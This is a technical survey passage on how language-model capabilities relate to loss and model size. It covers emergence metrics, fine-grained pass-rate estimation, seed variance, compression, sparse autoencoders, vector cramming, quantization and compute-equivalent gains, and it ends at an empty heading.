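As loss falls, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score on ten-token answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look sharper because it can record a low score as zero. A model with a true score of 0.7% has about an even chance of getting every question wrong on a test of 100. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true, but it reproduces the general pattern.

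"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the arithmetic skills of GPT-3 models to test whether sudden jumps in task score come from the choice of metric. The jump disappeared when the paper counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, and with more test questions even the smaller models scored above chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench tasks that other researchers had labeled as emergent. More than 92% of the reported cases of emergence used one of two all-or-nothing metrics, which required either an exact match or the highest probability on the correct option.

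The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the choice of metric doesn't explain the jumps on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for emergence, which divides the full range of scores by a typical step between neighboring models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The formula does miss such cases, but four scores can't show whether the jump is a real break or a steep part of a smooth curve.

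All-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump, since the thresholds Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval remained under continuous metrics. They also point out that a model's Brier score can improve without the model knowing anything about the subject. This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

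The choice of metric changes the shape of the curve relating task score to loss for models of every size. It therefore matters a great deal when comparing gains in score, but it is no reason to expect models with equal loss to score differently.

### Measuring very low pass rates

A smoother metric may not measure what a developer cares about, such as whether a program works. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the original pass-or-fail metric and measured the pass rate more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and allowed up to 100,000 attempts, so they could detect pass rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

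They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and general text. On three tasks, pass rates closely followed

pass rate = exp(−c ÷ N^α)

where c and α are constants for the task. This follows from the same reasoning as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, if the loss on every token of a correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size. Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made one forecast from each model's average pass rate and another by fitting each question separately, with help from the loss on correct answers.

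| Task | Training text | Actual pass rate | Forecast from averages | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | Code and general text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

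The paper highlights the first forecast, which was off by 0.05% of the actual value. The other forecasts by question were off by 2% to 19%. These are good results for pass rates that would often be zero on an ordinary test, but the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used in the fit.

Hu and colleagues also measured how loss relates to pass rate on HumanEval:

−ln(pass rate) ≈ 0.22 × total loss on the reference solution

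Lowering the total loss by 1 nat therefore multiplies the pass rate by about 1.25. If only the reference solution could pass, the factor would be 2.7. Many different programs can solve a problem, which probably explains the difference. At this rate, the 3-bit gap in the earlier comparison of architectures would raise the pass rate by a factor of only about 1.6, not eight. This estimate comes from small models and problems they could sometimes solve, so it may not hold for other models or problems.

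Finer measurement didn't make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model has to follow an unusual pattern given in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster compared with the formula. The smallest models never solved the other three, even with 100,000 attempts, so the curves for those tasks were incomplete. Each task had only 20 questions. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

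### Different results from different random seeds

Chance can also make a score jump. A random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text, and most scaling studies train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well and another that did badly.

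As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly. Suppose failed models score 0%, successful models score 90%, and the share that succeed rises from 40% to 60% between two sizes. The average score then rises from 36% to 54%, but a researcher who trains one model of each size could easily see a jump from 0% to 90%.

Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, one group of models scored near 0% because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. The other group scored 25% or more. All the 1.5-billion-parameter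 models scored around chance or better on the same mixture.

The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. The models' training losses didn't split into groups. Models of the same size can therefore have similar training losses but very different scores, so a score gap between two sizes at equal loss might come from the seeds rather than their sizes. This risk is probably smaller in ordinary training, because the experiment started from partly randomized models and mostly tested whether they relearned an answer format. Repeating a comparison with several seeds would show how large the risk is.

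### How many tasks scale predictably?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against validation loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, then sorted the plots into six groups by shape. They counted 18 tasks (39%) as predictable because scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

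The count depends on this definition. Lourie and colleagues classify tasks with a late, sharp rise as unpredictable, even though an S-shaped curve describes them better than a line, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. They also give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might sort some of the plots differently.

A task can also look unpredictable because of how researchers tested it. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clear trend in another group's, which used a different number of answer options. The second group's models showed no trend on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ because their losses covered too narrow a range.

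A curve can be impossible to extrapolate and still be the same for models of every size, so the 39% is not the share of tasks on which models with equal loss score the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite the 39% figure and still assume that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities at equal loss, even if nobody could have predicted those capabilities. But the figure limits how many tasks can provide good evidence for that assumption, because an effect of size could easily go unnoticed if scores are very noisy.

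*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used S-shaped curves to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 3.56%. A neural network that also used each model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens reduced the average error to 1.99%.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skip loss altogether. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fit

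−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

where Q is the score and C is training compute. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If α is about 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. Starting from 1%, each tenfold increase in compute would raise the score to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%. Equal multiples of compute therefore buy unequal gains in points, just as equal drops in loss do.

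Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ's science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. They also compared the formula with two-step forecasts.

| Method | Average error on larger runs, in points | Share of variation explained in the fitted runs |
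|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | 1.5 | 98.6% |
| Two steps, with a straight line from loss to score | 4.4 | 94.3% |
| Two steps, with an S-shaped curve from loss to score | 4.7 | 97.4% |

The paper reports an average error for the direct formula of 1.5 points in this comparison and 2.0 in the results by benchmark. Both figures are less than half the error of the two-step methods. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step methods' larger error to errors in the predicted loss, which the second step can magnify.

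The direct formula's fit uses only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't forecast when a model will first do better than guessing. Its constants also depend on the training text. Models trained only on C4 scored no better than chance on code and math.

To cover other ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues use a second formula:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula for task score had an average error of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit. It has the same form as the scaling law for loss, without the irreducible loss, which suggests a way to test the equal-loss claim. If both formulas hold exactly, models of every size share one curve of score against loss only if the two formulas have the same exponents and their values of A and B differ by the same factor. In that case, −ln Q is proportional to the reducible loss. Otherwise, parameters and training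 text contribute to the score in different proportions than to the loss, and models with equal loss can score differently.

Forecasting a larger model's score is hardest when all the small models score near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the questions easier by giving models part of a correct solution, either the beginning or a random selection of its words. It fits an S-shaped surface to scores at many model sizes and hint levels, then uses that surface to predict a larger model's score without hints. In another version, a stronger model that can see the solution influences which tokens the smaller model chooses.

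On GSM8K, one series of models scored close to zero without hints until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. Using the stronger model for hints, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the surface to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. Its prediction for a model with a thousand times as much compute came within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. Models that all score zero can therefore differ in ability, and the difference can show in how much help each one needs.

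## Compression gains across model sizes: bits per character and reconstruction loss

Researchers use the word "compression" for three operations. A program can use a language model's predictions to shorten a text file losslessly. A method can encode a text, or the numbers a model computes while reading it, in a smaller representation and then try to reconstruct the original. Developers also shrink the models themselves by storing their parameters with fewer bits. Compression of text files is measured in bits per character, which is the model's loss in other units. Matching models on reconstruction error, or on the damage from shrinking their parameters, controls for much less than matching them on loss.

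### Loss is the length of a code

Arithmetic coding turns any language model into a file compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies this interval, which takes about −log₂(width) digits. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the tokens.

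The table shows the probabilities that two imaginary models give to the same four tokens.

| Token | Probability from model A | Bits | Probability from model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Whole text | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 6.64 |

Both models compress the text to 6.64 bits, plus a bit or two of overhead for the whole file, and both have a loss of 6.64 × 0.693 ÷ 4 = 1.15 nats per token. Two models with equal loss on a text therefore compress it equally well, even if they differ in size and in how their errors are spread across the tokens.

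### Counting the model's own size

Decoding the file requires the model, so the full compressed size should include the parameters. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) calculates this size for a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, counting two bytes per parameter. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so 8.3% equals 0.66 bits per byte.

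| Compressor | Code only | Code plus model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2% | 1,410.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model is the best compressor if only the size of the compressed text counts, but by far the worst if the size of its parameters counts too. The 3.2-million-parameter model is then the best, although it had an advantage because it was trained on the first tenth of the test text.

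The result also depends on how much text there is to compress. If the rates in the table stayed the same on more text, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model would overtake the 1-billion-parameter one at about 1.1 terabytes, where its smaller compressed output makes up for 12 gigabytes of extra parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would overtake the 7-billion-parameter one at about 6.6 terabytes. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with small transformers, where the best model size depended on the amount of text.

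The sender and receiver can also avoid sending the parameters by both training the same model on the text as it arrives, with the sender encoding each passage before the model trains on it. The total compressed size is then the sum of the losses during training plus the size of the training program. This favors models that learn quickly from little text, as larger models do, but both sides have to run the training.

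Counting a model's parameters as part of the compressed size doesn't help show whether model size affects ability at equal loss. Two models with equal loss compress the text to the same length, so the smaller model always has the smaller total. In the worked example, the parameters would add 14 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2 gigabytes for the 1-billion-parameter model. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which ranks models by how well they compress text, leaves out the parameters.

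The measured benefit of size can depend on the tokenizer. Delétang and colleagues trained some transformers on single characters and others on a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. The larger vocabulary improved the compression rate of a 200,000-parameter model from 22.9% to 19.3% but worsened that of a 38-million-parameter model from 6.4% to 9.0%. The larger model's rate was therefore 16.5 percentage points lower than the smaller model's with characters, but only 10.3 points lower with tokens.

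### Compression and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that compress text better also score higher on tasks. It tested 31 public models, with 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. The models came from many developers and differed in tokenizer, training text and architecture, so they were much more varied than the models in the studies of equal loss.

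They measured compression in bits per character, which is the total code length divided by the number of characters. To reduce the chance that models had seen the text before, they collected recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, about 100 million characters of each. They also gave every model the same context window of 1,900 tokens, because looking further back helps a model predict text but doesn't help it answer short benchmark questions.

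Across all three areas, the correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93. A straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. The table compares three benchmarks with compression of web pages, and its last column gives the squared correlation.

| Benchmark | Correlation with bits per character | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
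| HellaSwag | −0.881 | 78% |
| TriviaQA | −0.951 | 90% |
| MMLU | −0.890 | 79% |

Huang and colleagues suggested that the HellaSwag correlation is weaker because the models averaged over 80%, which left little room to tell them apart. They suspected that web pages were the wrong text for MMLU, since many of its questions come from exams and textbooks. When they measured compression on textbooks instead, the correlation strengthened to −0.930. Correlations were much weaker when they paired math benchmarks with web pages, or common-sense benchmarks with code.

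The fit for mathematics excludes Alibaba's Qwen models. These models gave unusually high probabilities to the least predictable tokens in GSM8K and MATH questions, which suggests that the questions were in their training text. Their math scores were also higher than the line predicted. Excluding them is reasonable, but it also improves the fit.

This is good evidence that loss on suitable text is a useful guide to scores, even across developers, but weaker evidence that size has no effect at equal loss. Larger models mostly compress better, so part of any direct effect of size would make the line steeper instead of adding scatter around it. An effect of two or three points could also be too small to distinguish from the scatter. A direct test would compare models of different size with the same bits per character, or check whether the larger models tend to lie above the line.

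### Is the relation linear for code?

In the preprint *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation on the three Python benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had used. They thought the tests were the problem. All three measured Python code completion, some models produced answers in formats that the scoring program couldn't read, and others had been trained on instructions resembling the benchmarks.

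They therefore put together a broader set of tests, covering several programming languages and the writing, repair, explanation and analysis of code. They also briefly trained every model further on the same 4,995 examples, to teach it the answer format without adding much knowledge. On one Python test, this training reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1. They measured compression on 17 million characters of code from projects created after the models' training text was collected.

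With these changes, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. The relation has the form

ln S = a − b × (bits per character)

where S is the score and a and b are constants. Each equal drop in bits per character then multiplies the score by the same factor. If a drop of 0.1 raises the score from 20% to 25%, another drop of 0.1 raises it to 31%. A straight line would predict a second gain of 5 points.

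Xuyang and colleagues prefer the logarithmic fit because its typical error was 0.057, against 0.115 for the linear one. But the first error seems to be in units of log score and the second in units of score, so the two may not be directly comparable. They also chose the logarithmic fit after comparing both on their data. Separate fits for each type of task were worse, and one benchmark, McEval, did not follow the curve.

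The two findings may describe parts of the same curve. An S-shaped curve is close to exponential where scores are low and close to a straight line in the middle. Hu and colleagues had already found an exponential relation between loss and pass rate on HumanEval for small models with low pass rates. An exponential relation can't continue indefinitely because the maximum score is 100%.

For comparisons across sizes, the effect of answer format matters more than the shape of the curve, which doesn't affect the equal-loss claim. After the format training, models moved closer to the shared curve, including some that had scored below it and some above. A score gap between two sizes at equal loss could therefore come from how the models write their answers.

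### Why reconstruction loss is a weaker control

Reconstruction loss measures the difference between an original and what a method recovers from a compressed version. Equal reconstruction loss is weaker evidence that two models are comparable than equal loss on text, though the two sound similar.

Two models that predict the same text have the same target, but when a method compresses activations (the numbers a model computes inside its layers), the target is different for each model. A larger model usually has more activations per token, and they may hold different information. A 10% error in the activations may therefore do more damage in one model than in another.

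When language models reconstruct the same text from compressed vectors, the result depends on both how much information the vectors store and how well each model predicts the text. Suppose a vector stores 2,000 bits about a text of 1,000 tokens. A model that needs 2 bits per token to identify the text could recover all of it, while a model that needs 3 bits per token would still be missing 1,000 bits.

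### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers use it to look for meaningful concepts in a model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders at OpenAI on GPT-2 small, on GPT-4 and on smaller models built in the same way as GPT-4. Their method computes

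z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so each reconstruction uses only k of the n available features. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between x and x̂. They divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess.

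With k fixed at 32, larger language models needed autoencoders with more features to reach the same reconstruction loss. Adding features also reduced the loss more slowly in larger models. A researcher comparing models of different sizes therefore can't match both autoencoder size and reconstruction loss.

The error also depends on how many features the experimenter gives the autoencoder and how many can be active at once. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, an autoencoder with 16 million features would have an error of about 0.30 with 32 active features and 0.21 with 256. They argue that comparing errors between autoencoders with different numbers of features is unfair, because having more features to choose from makes reconstruction easier. An autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by using a separate feature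 for each, but those features would be useless.

Reconstructions with the same error can also raise a single model's loss by different amounts. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of GPT-2 small with autoencoder reconstructions and measured how well the model then predicted text. At the same reconstruction error, the model had a lower loss with TopK autoencoders than with other types.

Researchers often score a reconstruction by comparing how much it raises the model's loss with how much setting the activations to zero does. Zeroing the activations ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but if zeroing raised the loss by 5 nats, the reconstruction would still raise it by 0.09 nats.

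Gao and colleagues therefore convert the increase in loss into pretraining compute. They calculate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the loss that the language model has with the reconstructed activations. For the same autoencoder, this was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The two numbers are compatible because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Under the refitted scaling law, cutting the training compute of a model like Chinchilla to a tenth would raise its loss by only about 0.08 nats.

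This conversion is a better basis than reconstruction loss for comparing models of different size, because it uses loss on text. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 with reconstructed activations has the same abilities as an undamaged model with the same loss, because the autoencoder could remove some abilities completely and leave others intact.

### Packing a text into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov et al. (2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from a single input vector, which normally represents one token. They kept the model's parameters fixed, put a trainable vector in front of the text, and adjusted it until the model predicted the text as well as possible. They trained a separate vector for each text.

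They used three measures:

- The longest text that a model could recover with at least 99% of tokens correct.
- Token gain, the number of correct tokens with the vector minus the number without it.
- Information gain, the total loss on the text in bits without the vector minus the total loss with it.

The gains exclude what the model could already predict without the vector, so they measure the vector's contribution more directly than text length does. The table gives results for excerpts from old books and for random sequences of words.

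| Model | Longest book excerpt, in tokens | Token gain, books | Information gain, books (bits) | Longest random text, in tokens | Information gain, random (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 71 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 81 | 431 | 72 | 630 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 158 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 426 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 720 | 3,292 | 460 | 3,383 |
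| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

The largest Llama model recovered about twice as many tokens from books as from random words, but the information gain was nearly the same for both. Kuratov and colleagues explain that a model can recover a text if its total loss on that text, before adding the vector, is below a fixed limit in bits. Ordinary prose takes fewer bits per token than random words, so the model can recover more tokens before reaching the limit.

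Larger models also stored more random text, so better prediction of language doesn't explain their whole advantage. The longest recoverable text ranged from 128 to 512 tokens among models with about 1 billion parameters, and was only 128 tokens for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that training quality also matters. They warn against comparing information gain between models with different vocabularies, which rules out a direct comparison of Pythia with Llama. Models within each family differ in their loss on ordinary text, so comparisons within a family are not at equal loss either.

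The choice of unit also affects how full the vector appears to be. An input vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, which is enough to list 1,931 tokens from its vocabulary if every token is equally likely. The token gain of 426 is 22% of that limit, but the information gain of 2,120 bits is 6% of the vector's bits.

### Perfect reconstruction with unequal damage

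A 99% success rate can also be misleading. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors were mostly in the first two tokens. This hardly matters when the test supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, as it did in the original measurements. But when the model continues from its own output, an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. In one set of runs, Llama models predicted 99% of tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens, but less than 1% when generating on their own.

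Their alternative adds one token at a time and continues only if the model can recover the whole text so far. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B stored an average of 1,438 tokens without errors.

Tarasov and colleagues then tested whether a vector that allows perfect reconstruction also preserves the text's usefulness. They placed the vector in front of each HellaSwag or ARC-Easy question and kept the original words. A vector that worked like a summary should not have lowered the scores. The scores with the vector cover only questions whose text the model reconstructed perfectly.

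| Model | HellaSwag without vector | HellaSwag with vector | ARC-Easy without vector | ARC-Easy with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |

All three models had zero reconstruction error, but their HellaSwag accuracy fell by 6 to 21 points. The largest model lost the most, though size may not be the reason, since each model came from a different family. On MMLU, where models had to write an answer, scores fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked the vector's influence in the first several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal but reconstruction failed. The vector seems to force the model to produce the text in a way that interferes with its normal processing.

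The paper also investigated why larger models can store more, by cutting models down to their first few layers and briefly retraining them. Qwen3-8B stored 625 tokens with eight layers and 774 with all 36, while Qwen3-4B stored 421 and 512. SmolLM2-1.7B stored 455 tokens with eight layers but only 335 with all 24, and with two or four layers it stored more than any of the larger models. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that capacity always rises with both depth and size, and they show that differences between model families can outweigh differences in size.

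### Quantization and model size

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, usually by rounding them to a small set of values. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The rounding usually raises the loss, but quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training, lets the model adapt to it.

*QuEST* (2025) treats lower precision as a reduction in the effective number of parameters:

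L = E + A/(eN)^α + B/D^β

The multiplier e is 1 at 16 bits and smaller at lower precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula, with a multiplier that levels off towards 1 as the number of bits rises.

The formula implies that the same reduction in precision increases a small model's loss more than a large one's. If e is 0.5, the refitted scaling law gives an increase of 0.097 nats for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.050 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The multiplier would have to fall to 0.29 for the larger model's loss to rise by 0.097 nats. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found this pattern in its experiments. For a given number of training tokens, larger models had a lower minimum number of bits at which the quantized model matched the loss of the full-precision one.

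*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that, with 4-bit parameters and activations, the gap in loss to the 16-bit model also grew with the number of training tokens, D. The effective-parameter formula can't produce this result, because its quantization penalty depends only on N. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) adds a multiplier on D to represent how rounding errors affect the updates during training.

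Both findings suggest that models with equal loss at full precision may have different losses after quantization. In the worked example, the smaller model would be more vulnerable to quantization, both because it has fewer parameters and because it has trained on about twenty times as much text. Researchers who compare quantized models at equal loss should therefore measure the loss after quantization.

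Quantizing two models to the same number of bits doesn't ensure that they degrade equally. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 quantized configurations from five model families on 11 benchmarks. At the same number of bits, some models kept most of their performance while others lost much of it, depending on their size, the quantization method and the task.

### Equal perplexity, different answers

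Quantization can change many of a model's answers while hardly changing its average performance. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On GSM8K, the original Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 54.6% and an 8-bit version scored 54.3%, but 14.3% of the answers flipped. About 7.3% of answers must have gone from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right. On TriviaQA, only 2.1% flipped. The paper also found that a quantized model and its original can have similar perplexity but assign quite different probabilities to individual tokens. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) likewise found that predictions flipped even when accuracy was identical.

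Some flips could be close guesses that happened to go the other way. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found a more systematic loss when they rounded activations instead of parameters to 4 bits. Each of their four models lost 3 to 17 times as many correct answers to factual questions as it gained. The models were most likely to lose rare facts. Each was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three had known as one that all three had known.

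With well-chosen settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on questions without a source text fell by 10% to 23%. A small change in loss can normally cause a large change in score, so comparisons at nearly equal perplexity are better evidence than these percentages that perplexity understates the damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, random noise of the same size as the rounding error produced the same perplexity but reduced TriviaQA accuracy by 3.1 times as much. In Qwen3-1.7B, two quantized versions differed by only 0.05 nats in loss but by 11 percentage points on TriviaQA.

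Perplexity still ranked methods well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of settings within each model, and in 33 of 34 pairs the setting that raised perplexity more also reduced factual accuracy more. They attribute exceptions to rounding small activations to zero, which deletes part of the information instead of adding something like random noise.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a similar problem in small quantized models. For the same change in perplexity, one model lost 43.6% of its word definitions, about twelve times the share that another lost. This fits with perplexity being an average over text in which rare words make up only a small share.

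Quantization can also damage a model's internal features before it affects perplexity much. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) applied the same sparse autoencoder to a model before and after quantization and checked whether each feature still responded to the same tokens. In Gemma-2-2B with 6-bit parameters, 48.7% of features had become noticeably less reliable, although none had been destroyed.

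A large quantized model can therefore have the same loss as a smaller full-precision model without having the same knowledge. Sathyanarayanan and Xu recommend reporting a test of factual knowledge alongside perplexity. A comparison across sizes should run that test on both models before and after quantization, so that a difference caused by rounding isn't mistaken for an effect of size.

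## Expressing a gain as a ratio of compute at equal loss

A difference in loss is hard to judge on its own. A new training method might lower a small model's loss by 0.05 nats and a large model's by 0.03, yet be more valuable for the large model, because each further reduction takes more compute when the loss is already low. Researchers therefore often convert the difference into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

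*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) builds on a framework that it credits to Davidson and colleagues (2023) and Ho and colleagues (2024). The paper treats the gain as a function instead of a single number, because the gain can depend on how much compute the old method uses.

### Turning a drop in loss into compute

If developers always divide compute between parameters and text in the best way, loss falls with compute as

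L = E + K/C^g

where K and g are constants. This follows from the scaling law for parameters and tokens. With the best division, the size term and the data term both shrink as the same power of C, and that power is g = αβ ÷ (α + β). The printed constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give g = 0.154, and the 2024 refit gives 0.178.

Solving for compute gives

C = (K ÷ (L − E))^(1/g)

Suppose that the old method has a reducible loss of r = L − E, and that the new method lowers the loss by δ with the same compute. To match it, the old method would have to bring its own reducible loss down to r − δ. Dividing the compute needed for r − δ by the compute needed for r removes K:

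compute-equivalent gain = (r ÷ (r − δ))^(1/g)

If g is 0.15, the exponent 1/g is about 6.7, so a small percentage change in reducible loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute nearly seven times as large. The table shows the change in compute equivalent to a 0.01-nat drop in loss.

| Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.14 |
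| 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.02 |

In the opening example, if the small model has a reducible loss of 0.5 nats and the large one 0.2, the small model's drop of 0.05 nats is equivalent to using 2.0 times the compute, and the large model's drop of 0.03 nats is equivalent to using 3.0 times.

A method that saves the same share of compute at every scale therefore removes the same share of the reducible loss, not the same number of nats. With g = 0.15, a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss removes about 10% of the reducible loss. That is 0.05 nats for a model with a reducible loss of 0.5 nats, and 0.02 nats for one with 0.2. On a plot of the losses alone, the two methods would converge as models grew, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the new method was losing its advantage.

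### Errors in the irreducible loss

The last two rows of the table also show how an error in E can distort the ratio. A researcher who sets E 0.1 nats too low might think a model's reducible loss is 0.2 nats when it is really 0.1. A drop of 0.01 nats would then seem to be worth 1.41 times the compute when it is worth twice the compute. Errors of this size are realistic, since Besiroglu and colleagues raised the estimate of E by 0.13 nats just by refitting the same runs.

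In practice, part of the error usually cancels, because researchers estimate E and g together. A higher E leaves less reducible loss to explain the same curve, so the fit compensates with a larger g. At 10²¹ FLOP, for example, a drop of 0.01 nats is worth 1.11 times the compute under the printed constants and 1.12 times under the refit, despite the different values of E. For small drops, the gain depends mostly on how steeply the loss is falling:

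ln(gain) ≈ δ ÷ (g × r)

The product g × r is roughly the drop in loss when compute grows by a factor of 2.7. Researchers can measure this drop directly wherever they have trained models. The cancellation fails if they take E from one source and g from another, or if they extrapolate well beyond their data.

The ratio also depends on whether the old method's extra compute goes only to more text or also to a larger model. Under the refit, lowering the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by 0.02 nats would take 2.1 times the compute if its size stayed the same, because more text no longer helps it much. Along the curve for the best combinations of size and text, the same drop takes only 1.3 times the compute. A compute-equivalent gain for a small, heavily trained model can therefore look large partly because the baseline's size was held fixed.

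### What repeated text costs

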